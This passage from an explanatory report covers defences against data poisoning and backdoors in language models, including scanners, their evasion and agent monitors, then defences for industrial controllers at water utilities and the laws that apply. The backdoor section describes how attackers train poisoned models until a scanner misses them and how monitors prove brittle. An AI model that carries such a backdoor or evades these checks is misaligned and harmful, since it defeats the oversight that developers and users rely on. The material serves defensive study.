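Suppose the ten genuine "normal" readings were 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Adding the five false readings makes fifteen, so the median is the eighth, which is 11. If the median "fault" reading is 20, the boundary moves only to 15.5, and a reading of 17 still raises the alarm. Larger false readings would not help the attacker, because five readings of 1,000 would raise the average to 340 but leave the median at 11.

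The median fails once the false readings outnumber the genuine ones. Nine false readings, each with a value of 25, put the median at 12 and the boundary at 16. With eleven, the median rises to 25 and the boundary to 22.5, which is above the typical fault reading.

A language model's training data has no single column of readings to take a median of, but developers can apply the same idea by ignoring or shrinking unusual adjustments that training examples make to the model's parameters. However, the only web page about a rare type of pump may also cause an unusual adjustment, so the model would lose uncommon knowledge along with some of the poison.

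**Voting with a guarantee.** In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi proved that a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change a classifier's answer, whatever those examples contain. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, say, 1,000 slices. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding one doesn't move any others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each slice.
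3. All 1,000 models classify the new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Imagine that the utility uses this to diagnose its pump. For one set of readings, 620 models vote for "worn bearing", 300 for "normal" and 80 for other faults. An added example goes into one slice, so it can change at most one model's vote. The attacker does best by switching a vote from "worn bearing" to "normal", which narrows the gap of 320 by two:

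> (620 − 300) ÷ 2 = 160

After 160 switches, both answers have 460 votes. If ties go to the original leader, the diagnosis is still "worn bearing", and the attacker needs a 161st poisoned example to change it. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different slice. The guarantee also applies to inputs with a trigger, so 160 added examples can't create a backdoor that changes this diagnosis.

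This defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. The protection also varies with the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added pictures on a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

The method is impractical for large language models. If a developer divided two trillion tokens into 1,000 slices, each would contain two billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The developer would have to run all 1,000 models for every answer, and freely written answers seldom match closely enough to be counted as votes for the same answer. The number of slices also limits the guarantee. Even if all 1,000 models agree, it covers only 500 added documents, far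 fewer than the roughly 500,000 in the main experiments by Hu and colleagues.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

The first methods for finding backdoors came from image classification. The spectral signatures method, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, requires both the trained model and its training data. The defender collects the model's internal representations of all the pictures with one label and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned pictures often lie far out in that direction because the model has learned to recognise the trigger as well as the object. The defender removes the most extreme pictures and retrains the model. An attacker can evade detection by using poisoned pictures whose internal representations resemble those of clean ones.

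Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) looks for backdoors without needing the training data. For each label, it calculates the smallest patch that would make the model give that label to any picture. If a stop-sign classifier needs a large patch for most labels but only a sticker-sized one for "speed limit", that small patch is probably a trigger. The method works less well when the trigger covers the whole picture.

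Defenders use pruning to try to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. They run clean inputs through the model and delete the units that hardly respond, hoping that these serve only the backdoor. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg combined pruning with further training and also showed how an attacker could move the backdoor into units that the model needs for ordinary inputs.

These ideas carry over poorly to language models. A classifier may have only ten labels to check, but a language model has too many possible triggers to try them all, so a practical scanner has to narrow the search first.

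**Microsoft's scanner.** Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow it by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their method, which Microsoft announced in February, has four steps:

1. They give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues the text, often with examples it has memorised, and poisoned examples appear more readily than clean ones. They repeat this with 510 different settings.
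2. They look for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. They place pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts.
4. They test the ten most suspicious pieces and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

In the third step, they give each candidate a score. Leaving out some corrections, it is:

> score = γ × attention from the question to the candidate + δ × unpredictability of the answer + ζ × likelihood of the model's normal answer

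The Greek letters are weights that the team chose. A real trigger should have a low score, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more predictable and stops giving its normal answer.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them itself. In 41 of the 47, a fixed tag made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner flagged 36 of these, or 88 per cent. In the other six, stating the year made the model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models tested.

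Thirteen clean models is a small sample, however. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing them all. The 88 per cent figure also comes from a backdoor that is fairly easy to recognise, since the same sentence appears every time. The team judged the insecure-code models with a test designed to find vulnerabilities in code. A defender who didn't know what kind of harm to expect would need a test for each kind.

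According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

**Backdoors triggered by meaning.** The scanner relies on memorised examples, but some backdoors leave few. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. When they looked for leaked training examples, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

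Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model was never trained on the trigger, so it can't imitate the suspect's activity on prompts about the trigger or related subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the most suspicious prompts would point an investigator to the books.

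The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored the top ten from 0 to 1, with 1 for the best possible ranking. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.44 on one measure and 0.74 on the other, while random order averaged 0.01. A backdoor with a fixed tag, like those Microsoft tested, scored 0.34. These scores show whether useful clues come near the top, but they aren't detection rates. The test was easier than a real investigation because the researchers had specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups.

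*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) reported that a calculation on a model's parameters could identify part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before building the test cases, which guards against choosing a rule to fit the results. It picked out a correct token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models tested were very small, and one was GPT-2-medium, from 2019. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the rule. In all eight, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first at some individual location in the parameters.

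Removing a backdoor is much easier once the defender has found its trigger, because they can train the model to answer triggered requests normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a removal method that starts from a known trigger. Without the trigger, a defender has to act on the model's internal mechanism, and the part that recognises the trigger may not be the part that produces the response. *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) reports that, in models with a backdoor that switched their language, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off other features did suppress it.

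*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that some specialised training also weakens backdoors whose trigger nobody has found. Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary safety training leaves such backdoors in place, and the 2026 result qualifies that finding only for the models and attacks tested.

### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

A published detection rate describes attacks that existed when the researchers ran the test. An attacker can download the same scanner, try it on a backdoored model and release the model only if it passes. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 fixed-output backdoors. If those misses were due to chance variations in training, an attacker would need to train about eight models, on average, to get one that the scanner misses, and wouldn't need to understand how the scanner works.

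Many backdoors respond to partial or altered triggers, which helps a scanner because it doesn't have to recover the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also activate backdoors. But an attacker who understands how the scanner works can make a backdoor harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could make a model ignore inexact triggers.

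Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their defence. The attacker trained the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's, but couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result is better evidence than a high score on old attacks, but it covers only the approach this attacker used.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models on a public website contain backdoors, and a scanner never flags a clean one. If it catches 88 of the 100, then 12 remain among the 9,912 models that pass. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, a useful reduction. If attackers have adapted and the scanner catches only 10, then 90 remain among the 9,990 that pass, and a clean scan lowers the chance only to 0.9 per cent. The user sees the same result in both cases and usually doesn't know which applies.

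Independent tests also give reason for caution. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several techniques on a range of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. They tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports methods that recovered the meaning of a trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

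Better scanners may close some of this gap, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain models, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

### Limiting what the model can do

A defender who may have missed a backdoor can still prevent it from doing much. For the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues to do harm, the computer has to let the agent run the attacker's command, connect to the attacker's server and start the program it fetches. The team recommends controls on these actions because they work whatever the trigger is:

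- A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent works. If the agent runs a malicious program there, the damage stays inside, unless the program finds a way out.
- Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The utility's assistant needs to read pump manuals, so it can have a read-only copy of them and no connection to the PLCs.
- An allow-list names the commands or internet addresses the agent may use. It would block a download from an unknown server, but an attacker could put the program on a public site that the list permits.
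- Human confirmation requires a person to approve risky actions. It works only if that person understands the command and doesn't approve every request out of habit.

A separate program can also check each proposed action or monitor the model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple monitors of this kind that scored above 99 per cent on test models, where the score is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite later research that found such monitors brittle, as their results depended heavily on the share of training data that was poisoned.

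Access restrictions can't prevent the harm a model causes by doing its permitted task badly. An assistant with no access to a PLC can still tell an engineer that the pump should stop at six metres, and the engineer might enter that number. A coding agent can insert a subtle flaw into a program using only the access its job requires. In these cases, the utility depends on people and tests to check the model's work, for example by comparing the recommended set point with the height of the tank.

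### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

High-risk systems under the Act include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that shuts down the waterworks' pump when the pressure becomes dangerous would therefore probably be covered. A detector that only looks for intruders would not be, although an attacker has good reason to poison it.

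These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

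Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method or set a minimum detection rate. A supplier could offer a clean scan as one of its measures, and the authorities would have to decide whether this was adequate against an attacker who could run the same scanner.

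## Defences for control systems

The waterworks' engineers can make it almost physically impossible for water to spill over the tank's rim by adding an overflow pipe below it. Nobody can fit a language model with a similar physical safeguard against harmful answers. Few dangers in a plant have such a simple remedy, however, so operators also use measures that keep intruders away from the controller or show that someone has altered it.

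Suppose an intruder who wants to flood the street loads a changed program into the pump's PLC, as intruders did at an American site in 2026. The pump still starts when the water falls to two metres but no longer stops at four, and the display constantly shows three and a half metres. The tank is five metres deep and fills at half a metre an hour, so it overflows at most six hours after the pump starts.

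### Keeping the intruder away from the controller

The FBI and its partners tell operators to disconnect PLCs from the public internet first. In July 2026 CISA saw attackers target more than 100 exposed American water systems, most often through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Unplugging a modem costs nothing, but staff then have to drive to the tank to read its level or restart the pump. CISA also warns that suppliers may have installed undocumented modems that routine scans miss, so a utility may not know about every modem it needs to unplug.

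Staff who need remote access can connect through a gateway, a separate computer that checks their identity before passing anything to the PLC. The gateway can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, even if the PLC cannot, and it can block repeated password guesses. The utility has to keep the gateway updated, because attackers target gateways too, as they did in Poland.

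The July update of the FBI advisory suggests private mobile networks as one option for remote sites. The intruder at the smaller Polish heat and power plant got in through such a network, because any device on it could contact any other. A utility that pays for a private network should therefore have the phone company block traffic between sites, so that the tank's modem can reach only the central server.

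Separating office and plant networks protects the PLC from an intruder who starts with a deceptive email to the billing department. Office staff read copies of the plant's data from a server in the intermediate network and never connect to the plant. The utility pays for firewalls, a second set of accounts, and someone to review the firewall rules, since a connection opened for a week's maintenance can easily stay open for years.

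A stricter defence is a one-way gateway, which has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a detector on the office side, joined by an optical fibre, so no data can travel back into the plant. Ordinary database software needs replies to work, so a program on each side imitates the system on the other. The NSA and its partners recommend these gateways, where appropriate, for sending data to a historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings. An intruder can't send commands through the gateway, even with a stolen password, but engineers can't use it for remote maintenance either. They have to bring software updates into the plant some other way, and those updates can be infected, as they were in the Havex attacks.

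### Protecting and checking the program

Many PLCs have a physical switch, often turned with a key. When the switch is in the "run" position, the PLC rejects new programs sent over the network, so the intruder can't load the flooding program without going to the cabinet. Engineers also have to go there to make changes, and must remember to turn the switch back. At the Saudi petrochemical plant, somebody had left the safety controllers' key in the wrong position.

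The FBI advises engineers to check the program before they turn the switch to "run", because the switch will also protect any changes an intruder has already made. PLCs without a switch may offer a password lock in software, which is weaker because an intruder can steal the password. Neither lock normally prevents changes to set points, because operators have to make them during ordinary work. To limit the damage from a false set point, engineers can write a maximum into the locked program, so that the PLC rejects any value above, say, 4.2 metres.

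Engineers can routinely compare each program with a trusted copy, not only after an attack. The utility needs a record of every approved change so that engineers can tell which differences are legitimate.

A weekly comparison would usually come too late to prevent a flood that takes six hours. It would be more useful against a program set to run on a certain date, or one that disables an alarm nobody has needed yet. Monitoring is faster, and the NSA and its partners recommend alerts when a computer writes to a PLC outside maintenance hours or makes a change without a work order. Such an alert could give staff several hours to stop the pump, provided that someone is there to read it, even at night.

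Both checks are weaker if the intruder controls the engineering workstation. The comparison then needs a clean computer, as the Stuxnet case showed, and a monitor may accept the intruder's changes because legitimate ones normally come from the same workstation. The NSA also recommends allowing only approved programs to run on the workstation. This keeps out much malware but doesn't stop someone from misusing the approved programming software.

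### When the bad command gets through

The float switch would still prevent the flood, because it has its own sensor and its own way of stopping the pump. If it relied on the PLC's depth sensor, one false reading could make both fail. A programmable safety controller also needs a separate workstation, or an intruder could alter it along with the PLC. A float switch wired to the pump has no program to alter, but it can jam, so staff have to test it regularly. If it jams in the raised position, the town may run short of water.

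Manual operation helps once staff know something is wrong. The FBI and EPA found that the harm to utilities in July 2026 depended partly on whether they could switch to manual operation. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* links to a podcast on how Minnesota's utilities stayed safe by doing so. To run the pump by hand, the waterworks needs a switch that bypasses the PLC, a gauge on the tank and staff who have practised using them. Practice takes working hours, and a long outage takes many more.

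The utility also needs copies of its PLC programs and settings, which the FBI advises keeping offline and testing. If the only copy is on the engineering workstation, an intruder can alter it, and staff will then reinstall the altered version. A drill in which staff restore one PLC, ideally a spare, shows whether the copy works and how long the restoration takes.

The table shows how each of these measures affects the flooding program, first for an intruder who comes in through an exposed modem on the PLC and then for one who has taken over the engineering workstation.

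| Measure | Intruder on the exposed modem | Intruder on the engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the PLC from the internet | Stops the attack | No effect |
| Gateway with a second proof of identity | Stops the attack if all remote traffic must use it | No effect once the intruder is inside |
| Separate office and plant networks | No effect, because the modem bypasses the firewall | No effect, because the workstation is allowed to reach the PLC |
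| One-way gateway | No effect, because the modem bypasses it | Blocks live commands through that link, but not malware that acts alone |
| Switch in "run" position | Stops the new program | Stops it until an engineer unlocks the PLC for an update |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Reveals the change | Fails on that workstation; reveals the change on a clean computer |
| Independent float switch | Prevents the flood | Prevents the flood |
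| Manual operation | Limits the harm once staff notice | Limits the harm once staff notice |

A utility could spend heavily on firewalls and still lose control of a pump to an attacker who gets in through a forgotten modem. A float switch that stops the pump at a set water level works no matter who sent the command to run it.

### Starting from the outcome that must never happen

Consequence-driven engineering takes the float switch's advantage as its starting point. Bochman and Freeman describe a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021):

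1. Managers and engineers choose the few outcomes that the organisation could not accept.
2. They map everything each outcome depends on, including equipment, software, suppliers and people.
3. They work out how an attacker could bring the outcome about.
4. They change the plant so that the attack can't succeed or, where that is impossible, so that staff will detect it in time.

A waterworks can prevent a tank from flooding the street by fitting an overflow pipe that carries surplus water to a drain. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and the water rises by half a metre an hour, so the tank gains 50 cubic metres an hour. The pump may be delivering 80 cubic metres an hour while customers use 30. The pipe must therefore be able to carry at least 80 cubic metres an hour, in case all the customers turn off their taps.

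A mechanical relief valve protects the pipework in a similar way. A spring holds a disc shut against the water, and the valve opens when the water pushes harder than the spring:

> opening pressure = force of the spring ÷ area of the disc

Software cannot override the spring in a relief valve. If the spring presses with 2,000 newtons on a disc of 20 square centimetres, the valve opens at 10 bar. A pipe that can withstand 12 bar will not burst if an intruder runs the pump against a closed valve, as long as the relief valve is large enough for the flow.

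Preventing some outcomes requires limiting the quantity of material available. For example, if an intruder could make a water plant add too much chlorine, the utility could connect the dosing pump to a container that holds only one kilogram. Emptying it into 400 cubic metres of water would add 2.5 milligrams per litre. If the water already contained a normal level of 1 milligram per litre, the total would be 3.5, below the American limit of 4, provided the chlorine mixed with the whole tank. However, staff would have to refill the container more often.

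Mechanical protection has weaknesses. Valves corrode and pipes block, so both need inspection. An overflow pipe does not stop a tank from running dry. In a French supermarket, a thermal switch on the defrost heaters could have limited the heat and reduced the risk of fire, but the food would still have thawed. There is no obvious mechanical stop for an attack like the one in Ukraine, because operators must be able to open circuit breakers.

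### What the guidance asks for, and who follows it

NIST's draft revision of the guide by Stouffer and colleagues, open for comments until 30 November 2026, reorganises the advice around the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. It places risk management under the framework's "Govern" function, which covers who is responsible for security decisions. Compared with the 2023 edition, the draft has more on water systems, building controls, food and agriculture, equipment tracking and network monitoring. It also adds advice on protecting system management functions, which an intruder could misuse from an engineering workstation. The 2023 edition stays current until NIST publishes a final version.

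The draft also applies zero trust, an approach in which defenders assume an intruder may already be inside and check every user, device and communication. The NSA published zero-trust guidance for OT in October. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that older equipment may not support the necessary controls. A PLC that can't verify who sent a command needs another device in front of it to verify the sender.

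Figures on exposure and compliance are incomplete. CISA's count of more than 100 covers only systems that it saw attackers target in one month, not all exposed controllers. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 exposed operator displays at American water facilities, 40 of which anyone could control without a password. Censys reported them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the manufacturer. Owners secured 58 per cent within about a month, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 per cent were still exposed. This suggests that many owners had not known about the problem.

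The EPA said in May 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had recently inspected did not fully comply with the Safe Drinking Water Act's rules on risk assessment and emergency planning. Federal agencies have also fallen short on the more basic task of listing their networked OT and similar devices. The deadline was September 2024, but two years later auditors found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

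Specialists disagree about what to do after an inventory. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants CISA to require federal agencies to separate networks, control remote access and prove that they can recover. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo objects that the coalition's report doesn't recommend updating devices, although attackers often get in through obsolete firmware. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens replies that many industrial devices can't be updated quickly without interrupting production, so operators must limit how far an intruder can move. Both companies have a commercial interest in the advice they give. At the waterworks, engineers can update the internet-facing gateway at once and leave the PLC behind it until a planned shutdown.

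### Can small utilities afford it?

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and many are too small to employ a security specialist. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in new grants to state and local governments, partly to replace old water controls and strengthen manual operation (ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*). Even if water systems received all $3 billion, each would get just under $20,000 on average. Arkansas City spent $105,000 on equipment alone after its attack, so grants on this scale would not modernise every plant.

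The cheapest measures don't require a modern plant, though the evidence for them varies:

- **Disconnect exposed controllers.** The evidence is best here. Many of the devices hit in 2026 should never have been on the internet, had factory-set passwords or none, and shared a network with office equipment, as Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports from the coalition. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, describes guidance from August that shows owners how to find their own exposed equipment. CISA also scans for it free of charge.
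- **Change the passwords.** In Poland, the display computers that didn't use the usual password escaped the wiper.
- **Turn the switch to "run" after checking the program.** This costs nothing on a PLC that already has a switch. The case for it rests mainly on how the switch works, since no study has compared plants that use it with plants that don't.
- **Keep an offline copy of each program and practise manual operation.** The FBI and EPA's account of the July attacks supports the second half of this advice directly.

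A utility that depends on an outside supplier can also ask the supplier to make the changes. Suppliers had set up several of the affected networks similarly, so a supplier that corrects its standard setup could protect many towns at once.

Even with these steps, thousands of small organisations must each correct the same settings. The FBI and its partners argue that security is ultimately the manufacturer's responsibility. They ask manufacturers to ship devices whose administration pages aren't open to the internet, to support multifactor authentication and to stop charging extra for basic security features. The argument is persuasive because a change made at the factory reaches every later buyer, including those who never read an advisory. It is harder to show how many attacks better defaults would prevent. Installers can undo a safe setting to make remote maintenance easier, and old controllers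 stay in use for a long time. If a utility replaces its PLCs evenly over 15 years, half will still have the old defaults after seven and a half.

Large buyers can put pressure on manufacturers. The International Society of Automation's *ISASecure to Develop Certification Scheme for Commercial Components Procured by US Government* (2026) announces a scheme that the NSA will use when it approves controllers for national security systems. A small waterworks might benefit if manufacturers sold the same products to everyone, but the scheme doesn't require them to.

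### What the law requires

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers energy, drinking water, waste water and other sectors. Organisations must manage their security risks, which includes keeping backups and checking suppliers. After a significant incident they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Member states had to turn the directive into national law by 17 October 2024, but many missed the deadline, so an operator's exact duties depend on its country. The directive generally applies only to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than 10 million euros in turnover, which leaves out many small waterworks. In the food sector, it covers wholesalers and factories but not shops.

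The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, including PLCs. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting their products' security, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, they will also have to ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Equipment sold before that date is exempt from these main requirements unless someone substantially modifies it, so the Act will do little to protect controllers already in place.

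American water utilities have fewer binding duties than large electricity companies, which must meet security standards. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, and write emergency plans, but the law doesn't require them to install particular protections. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states examine cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states sued.

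The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require covered organisations to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026. The advisories of July and August 2026 still only "encouraged" organisations to report attacks, apart from those that already had to report to the Department of Energy. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) found growing support for stricter oversight and more money after the July attacks. The directive that the coalition wants from CISA would bind only federal agencies, so the waterworks could choose whether to follow it.
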